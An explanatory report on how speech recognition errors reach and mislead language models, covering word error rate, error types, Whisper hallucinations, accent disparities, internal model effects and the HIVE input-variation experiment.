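# Speech recognition errors in the input of language models, and training on simulated errors as a defence

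## How speech reaches a language model, and how the damage is measured

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is the conversion of recorded speech into text by a program called a speech recogniser. Much of that text now goes to a language model before any person reads it. Voice assistants, meeting summarisers and systems that draft doctors' notes all use a language model in this way, to classify, answer, summarise or translate the text. The recogniser makes mistakes, and these become part of the language model's input. A common defence is to train the language model on text with simulated recognition errors, in the hope that real errors will then do less harm. How much this can help depends on what kind of harm the errors do.

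### From audio to transcript to answer

Engineers call a speech recogniser followed by a language model a cascade. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a typical modern recogniser. The program cuts the audio into short overlapping windows, one every 10 milliseconds, and turns each into a list of numbers for the energy at different frequencies. A neural network then converts the sequence of lists into letters or pieces of words, which form the transcript, including any errors. The reference text is the correct wording of what the speaker said, normally written down by a person. The language model, called the downstream model, receives only the transcript.

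A system can pass speech to a language model by pasting a recogniser's transcript into the prompt. In *Multilingual Long-Form Speech Instruction Following* (2026), a team at KIT, a German technical university, ran a recogniser named Parakeet over the audio and put its output after the word "Transcript:" in the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model. Such a prompt does not mark which words are doubtful. Voice assistants of the previous generation had more stages. *Data Augmentation for Training Dialog Models Robust to Speech Recognition Errors* (Wang, Fazel-zarandi and colleagues, 2020) lists separate modules for extracting the meaning, managing the dialogue, wording the reply and speaking it. The recogniser came first in those systems too, and its errors passed to the later modules.

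Some newer models take audio directly instead of a transcript. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared four of them with cascades built on Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser. For the three models with public weights, Billa paired Whisper with the same language model that the audio model uses, so that differences in reasoning ability would not be mistaken for differences in how well the systems handle speech. On clean recordings, the strongest cascade matched or beat all three of these models on topic, sentiment and commonsense questions. Under loud background chatter, the cascades held up better than all four audio models. The models tested are no longer recent (one was Gemini 2.0 Flash), so the ranking may have changed. Billa also found that the literal transcript emerges in the internal states of two of the audio models, which suggests that misrecognition is a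 problem for audio models too.

### Why a transcript is unfamiliar text

A language model receives its input as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Developers often follow this with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on examples of one task, such as customer requests labelled with what the customer wants.

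Most of the text that language models are trained on began as writing. Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, point out that speech breaks the rules of written syntax even before a recogniser processes it, because speakers hesitate and correct themselves mid-sentence. *Mind the Pause* (2026) addresses the same problem, that hesitations add spurious tokens and broken syntax to a model's input. Recognition errors add further noise. "Cereal" and "serial" sound the same but are different tokens, so a confusion that no listener could hear gives the model an unrelated input. Fine-tuning often doesn't prepare the model for this because, as Wang and colleagues note, developers tend to train downstream models on error-free text.

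### Counting the errors

The usual way to count recognition errors is to set the transcript against the reference text word by word. A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra word. With S, D and I for the three counts and N for the number of words in the reference text, the word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a patient says "move my appointment to the fifth of May" and the recogniser outputs "move appointment on to the fifteenth of May".

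| | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference text | move | my | appointment | – | to | the | fifth | of | May |
| Transcript | move | – | appointment | on | to | the | fifteenth | of | May |
| Error | | D | | I | | | S | | |

One deletion, one insertion and one substitution over eight reference words give a WER of 3/8, or 37.5%. A program aligns the two texts by finding the smallest number of edits that turn one into the other, and more than one alignment can have that number. Here one could equally pair "my" with "appointment" and "appointment" with "on", and call all three errors substitutions. This changes the tally of error types but not the WER. *A text-to-text Alignment Algorithm* (2025) gives a five-word sentence with eleven equally short alignments. This matters later in the report because some error simulators are based on such tallies.

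To calculate the WER for a whole test set, researchers usually divide the total number of errors by the total number of reference words. The result can exceed 100% because insertions have no upper limit. Researchers also normally tidy both texts first, by removing or standardising fillers such as "um", expanding contractions and writing numbers in a consistent format, so that these differences don't count as errors. Jurafsky and Martin give rough WERs for good systems around 2023–24 of 1.4% on clean audiobooks, 11% on meetings and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. In their worked example from a telephone call, the caller had left the portable phone upstairs. The transcript contains "I got it to the fullest I love to portable form of stores", and the WER is 76.9%.

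### Equal error rates, opposite meanings

This formula gives every error the same weight. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who says "there is some extra bleeding" and a transcript that reads "there isn't some extra bleeding". One word in five is wrong, so the WER is 20%. If the recogniser had produced "their is some extra bleeding", the WER would also be 20%, but hardly any reader would misunderstand it.

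Ellis and colleagues had two clinicians rate 298 misrecognised patient utterances by how much each error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. WER tracked the ratings poorly. The sample contained no perfect transcripts and had an average WER of about 51%, so the finding shows only that WER is poor at ranking flawed transcripts by danger. It may be better at telling good transcripts from bad ones. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, found a similar mismatch between WER and safety without selecting for errors. They mixed steady background noise into 272 simulated consultations and kept the downstream model fixed. The mildest noise raised WER by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the rate of notes that a second language model judged unsafe.

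A system's understanding of requests can also improve while its WER gets worse, as in a 2003 result by a different Wang and co-authors, cited in *SITAR* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). WER is nevertheless still the standard, as *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) notes. Jurafsky and Martin explain that this is because most researchers would like to give important words more weight but have not found a weighting that suits every application. To measure how much recognition errors harm a downstream model, researchers therefore have to compare the model's score on transcripts with its score on the reference texts.

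### Unfamiliarity and lost information

The two bleeding transcripts have the same error rate, but a model would fail on them for different reasons. A reader can still work out what the patient meant from "their is some extra bleeding". If a model fails on it, the text is probably unfamiliar because the model's training contained little like it. The right answer no longer follows from "there isn't some extra bleeding", because the error has removed the information needed to reach it. The "some" after "isn't" suggests that something went wrong, but too weakly to act on.

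Billa gives the idea a formal shape with mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let A be the audio, T the transcript and Y the right answer. What transcription throws away is

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

When this is close to zero, the transcript is about as informative about the answer as the recording, and Billa calls the task text-sufficient. When it is large, later processing of the transcript cannot recover what was lost, because nothing computed from T alone can carry more information about Y than T does (the data processing inequality). Sufficiency depends on the recogniser as well as on the task. One of Billa's commonsense questions concerned a mountie at a subway, and the answer was Toronto. The recogniser turned "mountie" into "Amante", which removed the hint of Canada, and the downstream model chose New York.

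In some settings, most errors come from information lost in transcription. Wang and colleagues trained four versions of a classifier for restaurant requests, with and without noisy training text, and more than 90% of the errors occurred in all four. In about 54% of the cases they examined, the transcript shared no words with what the caller had said; for example, "seafood" became "is serve". In another 32% the meaning had changed, as when "no Italian food" became "would like Italian food". They thought a human annotator would find it almost impossible to label such transcripts correctly. The transcripts had a WER of 27.9%, so a better recogniser would produce a different mix of errors.

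A human annotator is also an imperfect judge of what information a transcript still carries. If a particular recogniser often turns "Danish" into "the address", a model that has learnt this pattern can recover an answer that someone unfamiliar with the recogniser cannot. Training on realistic simulated errors could help a model learn such patterns in a way that training on random errors could not.

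A transcript can lose information even when every word in it is correct. Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam (2026), in *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification*, took correct transcripts of conversations and removed the fillers and punctuation, as many recognisers do. They then trained classifiers to label what each utterance does in the conversation, such as holding the floor. Scores fell even though the classifiers were both trained and tested on the stripped text. On recorded meetings, RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, dropped from 0.593 to 0.485 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. RoBERTa's earlier training on ordinary writing may have contributed to its drop, but a simple classifier based on word counts, which had no such training, also fell, from 0.409 to 0.361.

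Training can directly reduce only the model's unfamiliarity with recognition errors. The usual method is augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training examples and leaving their labels unchanged. For example, "find me a Spanish restaurant", with the label "Spanish", might be copied as "find me a spinach restaurant" with the same label. After fine-tuning on enough such pairs, the model learns to treat the second sentence like the first. Training cannot restore a "no" that the recogniser dropped. Where the transcript leaves several answers open, training can at best teach the model which of them is most frequent. That may raise the average score, but callers who want a less common answer still get the wrong result. Augmentation can also teach the model to misinterpret correct transcripts. If a copy reads "would like Italian food" but keeps the label of a refusal, the model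 may learn to treat real requests for Italian food as refusals.

### The recovered share

Since tasks differ in how much accuracy they lose, a raw gain of two or three points is hard to interpret. The recovered share expresses the gain as a part of the loss:

recovered share = (noisy score with the defence − noisy score without it) / (clean score without it − noisy score without it)

"Noisy" means the score on transcripts and "clean" the score on reference texts. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of reference texts and 78% of transcripts, and training with simulated errors raises the transcript score to 84%. Recognition errors had lowered accuracy by 12 points and the training restored 6, so the recovered share is 50%. The share is measured against the clean score rather than 100% because models also make mistakes on perfect text. When one of Billa's audio models and its matching cascade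 both misjudged the topic of a news item, the transcription was correct in 81% of the cases.

The clean score after the defence should be reported with this number. If the invented classifier now scores only 87% on reference texts, the defence has lowered its accuracy there by 3 points, and a service that also accepts typed requests will lose that accuracy on them. The clean score can also rise. In the smallest network that Wang and colleagues tried, training on noisy copies raised accuracy on reference texts from 87.74% to 94.28%. Part of that network's gain on transcripts therefore probably came from having more training examples and had little to do with recognition errors.

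In *GSLM2*, Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026) trained one small language model on correct text and another on Whisper's transcripts, then tested each on both kinds of input. In a test of telling real English words from invented ones, the model trained on correct text scored 79.5% on correct text and 70.6% on transcripts of speech. Training on transcripts raised the second score to 71.5%, recovering about 10% of the loss. One reason the recovery was small is that Whisper may turn an unfamiliar invented word into a real word or phrase, which removes the contrast being tested. In a second test, picking the sensible ending of a story, training on transcripts recovered about 21% of the loss. It also slightly raised scores on correct text in both tests. These figures are not an upper limit for the method. The training transcripts came from audiobooks, where invented words are rare, so the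 model had little chance to learn what Whisper does to them.

The formula doesn't work for their third test, on grammar, because the model with clean training did better on transcripts (71.0%) than on correct text (66.8%), so there was no loss to recover. This was partly because the synthetic voice in the test recordings spelt out capitalised words such as "WHO" in the ungrammatical sentences, which revealed the answer. The formula is also unreliable when the loss is only about a point, because a handful of test items can then move the share recovered from zero to 100%.

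## The mistakes speech recognisers make

A recogniser chooses words by how well they fit the audio and how likely they are as language. Most errors arise when these two criteria conflict, or when the audio is too poor to distinguish between several likely phrasings.

### Sound against expectation

Developers can combine the two grounds by adding a recogniser's score to the score of a separate language model trained only on text. Under the usual rule, which Peyghan, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement*, set out, the program looks for the words with the highest value of

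log P(words | audio) + λ log P(words)

The first term comes from the recogniser and the second from the language model. Developers tune the weight λ on recordings kept out of training. The full rule has a third term that discourages transcripts of implausible length. Many recognisers run without the separate language model, but a network that learns to produce transcripts also learns which words tend to follow which, and this still shapes its output. Researchers call this learned knowledge of word order the internal language model.

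The common types of error follow from this trade-off. Homophones fit the audio equally well, so the recogniser can use only context to choose between them, and it tends to choose the more expected word. *Lost in Transcription* (Havare, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which "C editors", meaning programs for writing code in the language C, was transcribed as "see editors". Fast speech or noise can also blur the difference between words that sound similar but not identical. In the same transcript, "in" became "and".

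Speakers rarely pause between words, so a recogniser also has to infer where one word ends and the next begins. A small version of Whisper turned "hungry action hippos fruit" into "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?" (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025, *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*). It moved the boundary between the first two words and added "in", a word so short that it needs little support from the audio. For the same reason, recognisers can easily leave out short words. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) describes European Parliament recordings in which "Thank you Mr. President" becomes "Mr. President", though the recognisers' training also contributes to that error.

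The second term penalises rare names most. Suppose a programmer says "realloc", the name of a function in C, and λ is 0.3. With invented numbers, "realloc" might score −0.5 for its fit to the audio and −20 for its likelihood as language, a weighted total of −6.5. "Real lock" fits the audio less well, at −2.5, but is likelier as language, at −12. Its total is −6.1, which is higher, so the recogniser outputs "real lock". One of Havare and colleagues' transcripts contains this error.

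A speech recogniser can replace an unlikely word with a likelier one even when the audio is clear. Alderete, Hui and Mohan (2025), in *Evaluating ASR robustness to spontaneous speech errors*, ran WhisperX, a version of Whisper for long recordings, on 5,300 slips of the tongue from podcasts. When speakers mispronounced a word, WhisperX wrote the intended word in 81% of cases and the actual mispronunciation in 2%. When they said the wrong word, it wrote the intended one in 43% of cases. Some speakers had corrected themselves straight afterwards, so the audio also contained the right word, and the program that sorted the outcomes was only about 85% accurate. These corrections mostly help a language model that receives the transcript, but the same tendency introduces errors when the speaker meant the unlikely word.

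The intended word appeared in the transcript even more often when the speaker broke off the wrong word halfway, probably because half a word is weaker evidence than a whole one. When the audio provides less evidence, the recogniser relies more on which words are likely.

### Fluent mistakes and missing hesitations

Older recognisers often relied on language models that looked at no more than four or five words at a time. These models could make neighbouring words plausible but could not keep a whole sentence coherent. The result is text like "I love to portable form of stores", from the telephone transcript in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook.

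Recent recognisers take much more context into account. In the March 2026 version of the public ranking from *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), four of the six most accurate systems on short English clips produced their text with a large language model first trained on written text. Their mistakes therefore tend to be grammatical and plausible, which makes them harder to notice. This contrast with older recognisers rests more on how the systems work than on error counts, and recent recognisers still confuse similar sounds. Across the 20 recognisers that Atwany and colleagues tested, such confusions were the most common errors on most test sets, excluding invented text.

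Newer recognisers also tend to leave out hesitations. Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, transcribed 111 people in Scotland, with a median age of 62, talking about their lives during the Covid lockdown. Three versions of Whisper had WERs of 8.6% to 10.1%. Deletions accounted for 4.1 to 4.6 percentage points of that, nearly half of all errors, and the models were especially likely to omit hesitations such as "erm". Developers have little reason to prevent this, since the usual scoring ignores fillers.

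The mix of errors varies with the material. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) reports that WhisperX made 84 substitutions, 46 deletions and 27 insertions in 484 words of audio from body-worn cameras, a WER of 32.4%. Deletions were under a third of the errors.

### Invented text

A recogniser can also write whole phrases that nobody said. Researchers call these hallucinations, which *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) defines as fluent, coherent output with no connection to the input. Unlike the errors above, they do not sound like what was said. In one example from Atwany and colleagues, the speaker says "ripped ocean jumper" and Whisper large-v3, the largest current version, writes "Thank you."

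The best-known study is *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024), as recounted in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026). Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech by people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. Of these, 38%, or about four in every thousand clips, were harmful in themselves, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority. Invented text was more common for speakers with longer pauses, so people with aphasia were more exposed to it.

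Later studies have concentrated on audio that contains no speech, where any words in the transcript must be invented. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) examined how the type and length of a sound affect the result. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports an overall hallucination rate of 40.3% for large-v3. Rates were higher in Zolkepli's own tests and in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026). *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) covers newer recognisers.

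| Audio without speech | Recogniser | Clips with invented text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room sound | Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | Zolkepli |
| Music | Whisper large-v3 | 97.0% | Zolkepli |
| Other sounds | Whisper large-v3 | 89.9% | Zolkepli |
| Non-speech test set | Whisper large-v3 | 86.9% | Aparin and colleagues |
| Noise | Qwen3-ASR | 25.2% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |
| Noise | Funasr-ASR | 29.3% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |

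The table is not a ranking of the recognisers, because the sounds, settings and counting rules all differ. Zolkepli counted only output that contained words. If a lone full stop also counts as output, all three OpenAI versions tested wrote something on every clip. Zolkepli also ran Whisper without the step in which it retries a doubtful passage with different settings. Some popular software for running Whisper also lacks several of its built-in safeguards.

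The cause is how the recogniser weighs the sound against which words are likely. The part of Whisper that writes the text is a language model with no symbol for silence, so when the audio contains little or no speech, it produces likely text. Which text is likely depends on the training data. For example, Atwany and colleagues mention earlier work that links the phrase "Thank you for watching" to YouTube material. Whisper may also get stuck repeating the same text. Zolkepli tested a smaller, faster version of Whisper on clips in which a speaker repeats a word or phrase a known number of times. In the worst 5% of cases, it wrote at least 18 times as many repeats as the speaker said.

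Recordings of ordinary speech trigger this far less often. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips where a recogniser had written words over a stretch without speech or repeated one token six or more times. Such clips made up 2.94% of meetings recorded with distant microphones, 0.41% of podcasts and videos already cut to the speech, and 0.01% of carefully prepared readings. A test on prepared readings would therefore find almost none of these errors.

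*Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recognisers, including Gemini 3 Pro and Whisper large-v3. Inserting three to five bursts of noise, each under half a second, into English conversations raised the average WER from 19.9% to 87.6%. In Japanese and Korean, the character error rate rose above 100%, a sign that the recognisers had added a lot of text. The same treatment raised the WER for English read speech only from 4.1% to 6.7%.

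Speech recognisers also struggle with very short utterances. Tay and colleagues found hallucinations in between 20.5% and 38.5% of transcripts of English clips shorter than six words, depending on the recogniser. For clips cut off in mid-sentence, the range was 6.1% to 12.4%. Their definition of hallucination is broader than the one in *Careless Whisper* and includes small mishearings that greatly change the meaning, such as "no I can" becoming "no I can't".

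Training a recogniser to write nothing when no one is speaking may make it miss real speech. A version of Whisper fine-tuned for Malay, with non-speech audio in the training data, wrote words on only 16.7% of Zolkepli's silent clips. But it also recovered only 41.1% of the phrases that were actually spoken, against 69.8% for the original model. To fix this, Zolkepli added recordings of a synthetic voice speaking the phrases that Whisper usually invents. The best resulting model invented words on 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases, but it still wrote words on 47.8% of real recordings without a voice.

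### Punctuation, numbers and identifiers

Researchers standardise the reference transcript and the recogniser's output before calculating the WER, so it does not count missing punctuation or capital letters, or the difference between "zero" and "0". "Let's eat, Grandma" and "lets eat grandma" could score as equal. A downstream model, however, receives the recogniser's unedited text, and Srivastav and colleagues note that not all recognisers produce punctuation and capital letters.

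Exact values are a harder problem because a single wrong character makes them useless. *VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 systems on 300 recorded workplace passages containing 1,482 items such as identifiers, file paths and commands. The best score was 91.8% for individual items and 68.7% for recordings with every item correct. This gap is roughly what one would expect, since each recording has about five items and an 8% chance of error on each spoils around a third of the recordings. The systems' ranking by WER barely predicted their ranking on this test.

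Many of the errors involved symbols, separators and the boundaries of an item, which are all common in code. Programmers write names such as "getUserInfo" as one word with internal capitals, which speech does not convey, and Havare and colleagues found that recognisers may write this name as "get your info". Recognisers also make mistakes with spoken operators, and tend to drop "equal equal" (==) or turn it into ordinary words. A person who knows the program could often repair such a line, but a search for the function's exact name would fail.

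### Error rates in 2026

Speech recognisers make few errors on clean read speech. Zolkepli measured a WER of 3.5% for Whisper large-v3 on a standard audiobook test. The best system on the March 2026 leaderboard averaged 5.42% over several kinds of short English clip, and the best on long recordings averaged 7.32%. Conversation, including telephone conversation, is much harder to recognise. For *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) had speakers play customers and agents over an internet telephone service, then tested twelve open models from other developers. *Beyond Fresh Starts* (Chattopadhyay, Erdmann and Ostendorf, 2026) used two older collections of real telephone conversations, Switchboard and CallHome.

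| English speech | Recognisers | WER | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read sentences | Average of seven | 4.1% | Tay and colleagues |
| Conversation | Average of the same seven | 19.9% | Tay and colleagues |
| Role-played call-centre calls | Twelve open models | 8.3–16.0% | Beck and colleagues |
| Telephone, Switchboard | Two low-delay models | 10.9–12.0% | Chattopadhyay and colleagues |
| Telephone, CallHome | The same two | 13.8–15.4% | Chattopadhyay and colleagues |

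The telephone line is probably not the main reason for the higher rates. When Tay and colleagues passed their English conversations through simulated telephone encoding, the WER rose by 0.6 to 3.0 points, far less than the difference between reading and conversation. People can also follow this speech, with human listeners averaging an error rate of 4.7% on samples from the whole benchmark.

Voice agents must also reply quickly, which makes recognition harder. The two models that Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested transcribe while the caller is still speaking, with a delay of 160 milliseconds. Most commercial agents clear the recogniser's memory at the start of each turn. When this was done, the models got the first word of a turn, which is often "yes" or "no", wrong 32% to 51% of the time. Keeping the memory from the last substantial turn cut the highest error rate from 51% to 35%.

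How a recording is split into segments can affect accuracy as much as the choice of recogniser. On the calls Beck and colleagues studied, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 10.7% when people marked the segments by hand and 42.9% when software cut the recording every 30 seconds. The WER of Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, the most accurate model in that study, stayed between 7.4% and 8.3% whatever the segmentation method.

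Scores on public tests also overstate recognisers' accuracy. Lebryk and colleagues, at the voice-technology company Hume AI, studied a popular test built from European Parliament recordings, in which about 3% of the words in the reference texts appear to be wrong. The highest-scoring open models often reproduced these errors instead of transcribing what was said, for example by leaving out "Thank you" before "Mr. President". Some models even wrote the correct number after the researchers had silenced it in the recording. The effect was often weaker with new speakers from the same parliament, so these models had learnt something about the test that does not carry over to other speech. Beck and colleagues made new recordings partly to avoid this problem, so their figures are a better guide to what a call centre can expect.

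### Differences between speakers

An average WER can hide large differences between groups. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) cites the best-known result, a 2020 Stanford study in which five commercial recognisers had an average WER of 35% for Black speakers in the United States and 19% for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary or grammar cannot explain it. The Stanford researchers traced it to how the systems handled the sound.

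More recent studies still find gaps. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) compared four commercial systems on speakers from the Pacific Northwest. The mean WER was 15% for white speakers, 20% for African Americans, 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for Mexican Americans. The ratio of Black to white speakers' error rates is smaller than in 2020, but the recordings and systems differ, so this is weak evidence of progress. The results also varied widely between systems. Amazon's had a WER of 9% for African Americans and 7% for white speakers, while Google's had 26% and 16%.

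Beck and colleagues recorded fourteen accents under similar conditions. Averaged over the twelve models, the WER was 6.2% for Australian speakers, 7.1% for general American, 10.1% for African American, 11.7% for British, 13.9% for Indian and 14.8% for Singaporean. Each accent had only 10 to 16 speakers, so a few individuals could shift these numbers. Models with a lower average WER did not always have a smaller relative gap between accents.

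Error rates also vary with the speaker's age. The seven recognisers in Tay and colleagues' study had WERs of 18.2% to 29.4% on English-speaking children, compared with 0.2% to 2.9% on speakers over 50.

When speakers mix languages, a recogniser may get almost all of one language wrong. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Okocha and Grant (2026) tested eleven systems on 2,000 utterances that combine English with Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria. Nearly all had error rates above 97% on the Yoruba words but did far better on the English ones, and errors clustered where the speaker switched into Yoruba. A language model given such a transcript would receive the English part of the request but little usable text from the Yoruba part.

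## How a wrong transcript misleads a language model

When a recogniser writes "weak" for "week", the language model receives an ordinary English word, and only the surrounding text can show that it is wrong. A typing error such as "wekk" looks wrong even without context, so the two kinds of error cause different problems inside the model.

### One wrong word inside the model

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it learnt in training. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward network then transforms the list at each position separately. Each resulting list is the model's internal representation of a token in its context.

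Typing errors can disrupt a word as soon as the text is split into tokens. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, give the example of "young", which is one token, but becomes two, "you" and "neg", when mistyped as "youneg". The model then has to assemble the word from pieces. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied this assembly by splitting ordinary words into unusual pieces. In Llama 2-7B, attention in the second layer carries a weak signal from the earlier piece to the last one, where the feed-forward network combines the two. All twelve models they tested did most of this assembly in the first 6% to 30% of their layers.

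A language model can fail to assemble a word from its pieces. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama predicted sensible next words such as "technology", much as it did for the whole word. When they split it into "advance" and "d", Llama predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" began a new word. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that models also fail on words that tokenisers normally split, 23% of which never became readable in the model's internal representations.

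Suppose a question about how many sheets of paper Miguel uses in a month is transcribed with "two pads a weak" instead of "two pads a week". If "weak" has its own token, as common words usually do, the model doesn't have to combine several tokens to represent it, and it represents the word as meaning feeble. In a model that generates text, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the error leaves the representations of the words before "weak" unchanged but can affect those of every word after it. The model then has to infer from the rest of the sentence that the unit of time is a week.

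Language models can repair some errors in their input. Tsuji and colleagues looked for neurons that respond more to typing errors than to correct text, and found many in the middle layers, where models take in the wider context. They switched off such neurons, 0.5% of the total, in the smallest Gemma 2 model. Its accuracy at naming a word from a definition with one typing error fell from 86% to 73%. Accuracy on correct definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons do more than repair errors. The experiment used misspellings, and real but wrong words may involve other parts of the network.

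Knowing which words sound alike helps a model undo a homophone error. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) found information about pronunciation in the internal representations of several text-only models, mostly between 20% and 60% of the way through the layers. However, such models seem to use this information poorly. In *Phun-Bench* (2026), a test in Chinese, people recovered words from their homophones almost perfectly, while language models did much worse.

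There is little direct evidence on how models represent misheard words. The closest work concerns models that take audio instead of a transcript. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) converted the representations in the middle of such models into the nearest written words. As the audio of "lime" came in, the decoded word was first "lie", and for "Pakistan" it was first "pack". Both then changed to the right word, but in other cases the paper found a wrong word that sounded similar. These were exploratory observations, partly on single spoken words. A text model in a cascade can't correct itself this way because it receives only the transcript.

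### Why a plausible word can mislead more than a typing error

*Equal CER, Unequal Damage* (Nguyen and Zang, 2026) ranks errors by how hard they are for a reader to notice and repair. The paper studies software that reads text from images, but the same reasoning applies to speech. "Strategicallv" is harmless because anyone can see what it should be. But if the agency name "AGFD" becomes "ACFD", the text names a different organisation and a reader can't see that anything changed. The most severe level is for text that reads perfectly but is false. A check against a word list will miss errors that form real words.

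Misspellings also give language models a useful signal that a word is wrong. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that they could detect most corrupted words solely from how the tokeniser had split them. They then built a program to replace suspicious words with likely corrections. It restored the original word 67% to 70% of the time but did not significantly improve accuracy for any of the four models on either of two tasks. Their explanation is that a confident wrong correction does more harm than the fragments it replaces, because the fragments at least show that something is wrong.

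Errors in numbers are the clearest case, because swapping two digits can turn 48 into 84, which is just as valid. Zhu and colleagues took arithmetic problems that models had solved correctly and swapped neighbouring characters in some of the words. The models then failed on 77% of the problems in which a number had changed and 33% of the others. Part of the difference arises because numbers matter more in arithmetic, whether or not the error is visible. In a related experiment, the same kind of error lowered accuracy by 21.0 percentage points when it was in the relevant part of a problem and by 2.5 points when it was in an irrelevant sentence.

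Zhu and colleagues also tested whether misdirected attention explains why misspellings lower accuracy. They ran models on misspelt problems while forcing them to use the attention pattern from the correct text. This caused a further significant drop in accuracy in three of the four models. Restoring the correct embeddings as well recovered 45% to 71% of the lost accuracy in three models. Attention to the right position therefore doesn't help if the content there is wrong. A homophone probably puts the wrong content there without disturbing attention much, though the experiment did not test that.

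A general warning about errors does little to help. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) gave language models a correct passage and a question transcribed by Whisper. In one transcript, "the Qing dynasty" became "the first dynasty". Jung and Choi added a note that the question might contain recognition errors, without identifying the suspect words, and asked the models to infer what the speaker meant. The share of exactly correct answers changed by less than one percentage point for three models and fell by 3.5 points for the fourth.

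### The HIVE experiment

Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, built a tool called HIVE (Human Input-Variation Engine) to find out which changes to a question do the most damage. It alters a written question in seventeen ways, eleven that imitate dictation and six that imitate typing mistakes. They tested five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. Of the six benchmarks, three contained school arithmetic problems, one asked for short programs and two were multiple choice. They used up to 200 questions from each, ran everything five times and compared each answer with the same model's answer to the original question. They left answer options and formatting instructions unchanged.

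Language models wrote HIVE's conversational, formal, tidied and compressed versions, and fixed rules produced the rest. HIVE therefore measures the effects of spoken wording, of the clean-up that dictation software applies and of a few isolated features of transcripts. It contains no real recognition errors, because no speech recogniser was involved.

The relative change column in the table compares accuracy on the altered questions with accuracy on the originals, using the geometric mean of the accuracy ratios across the six benchmarks. The other two columns give the change in percentage points on GSM8K, an arithmetic benchmark, and on the science and engineering part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark.

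| Alteration | Relative change, all benchmarks | Arithmetic, points | Multiple choice, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dictation** | | | |
| Compressed into a short textbook question | −24.1% | −26.3 | −1.3 |
| Tidied in the original order, by Llama | −8.1% | −6.4 | −1.8 |
| Conversational, then fillers removed | −7.6% | −6.2 | −1.3 |
| Conversational wording | −7.4% | −5.7 | −1.6 |
| Tidied in the original order, by Qwen | −7.0% | −6.6 | −1.2 |
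| Fillers added to the written question | −4.4% | −3.4 | −1.9 |
| Formal spoken wording | −4.1% | −2.6 | −1.7 |
| Capitals and punctuation removed | −2.7% | −2.2 | −0.1 |
| Numbers written as words | −2.0% | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Homophones swapped | −0.4% | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| Some short function words dropped | −0.2% | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| **Keyboard** | | | |
| Letter replaced at random | −5.9% | −5.1 | −1.8 |
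| Letter replaced by a neighbouring key | −5.0% | −4.2 | −1.4 |
| Two letters swapped | −2.8% | −1.9 | −1.3 |
| Neighbouring letter added | −2.1% | −1.3 | −1.4 |
| Letter doubled | −1.4% | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Space left out | −0.9% | −1.0 | −0.7 |

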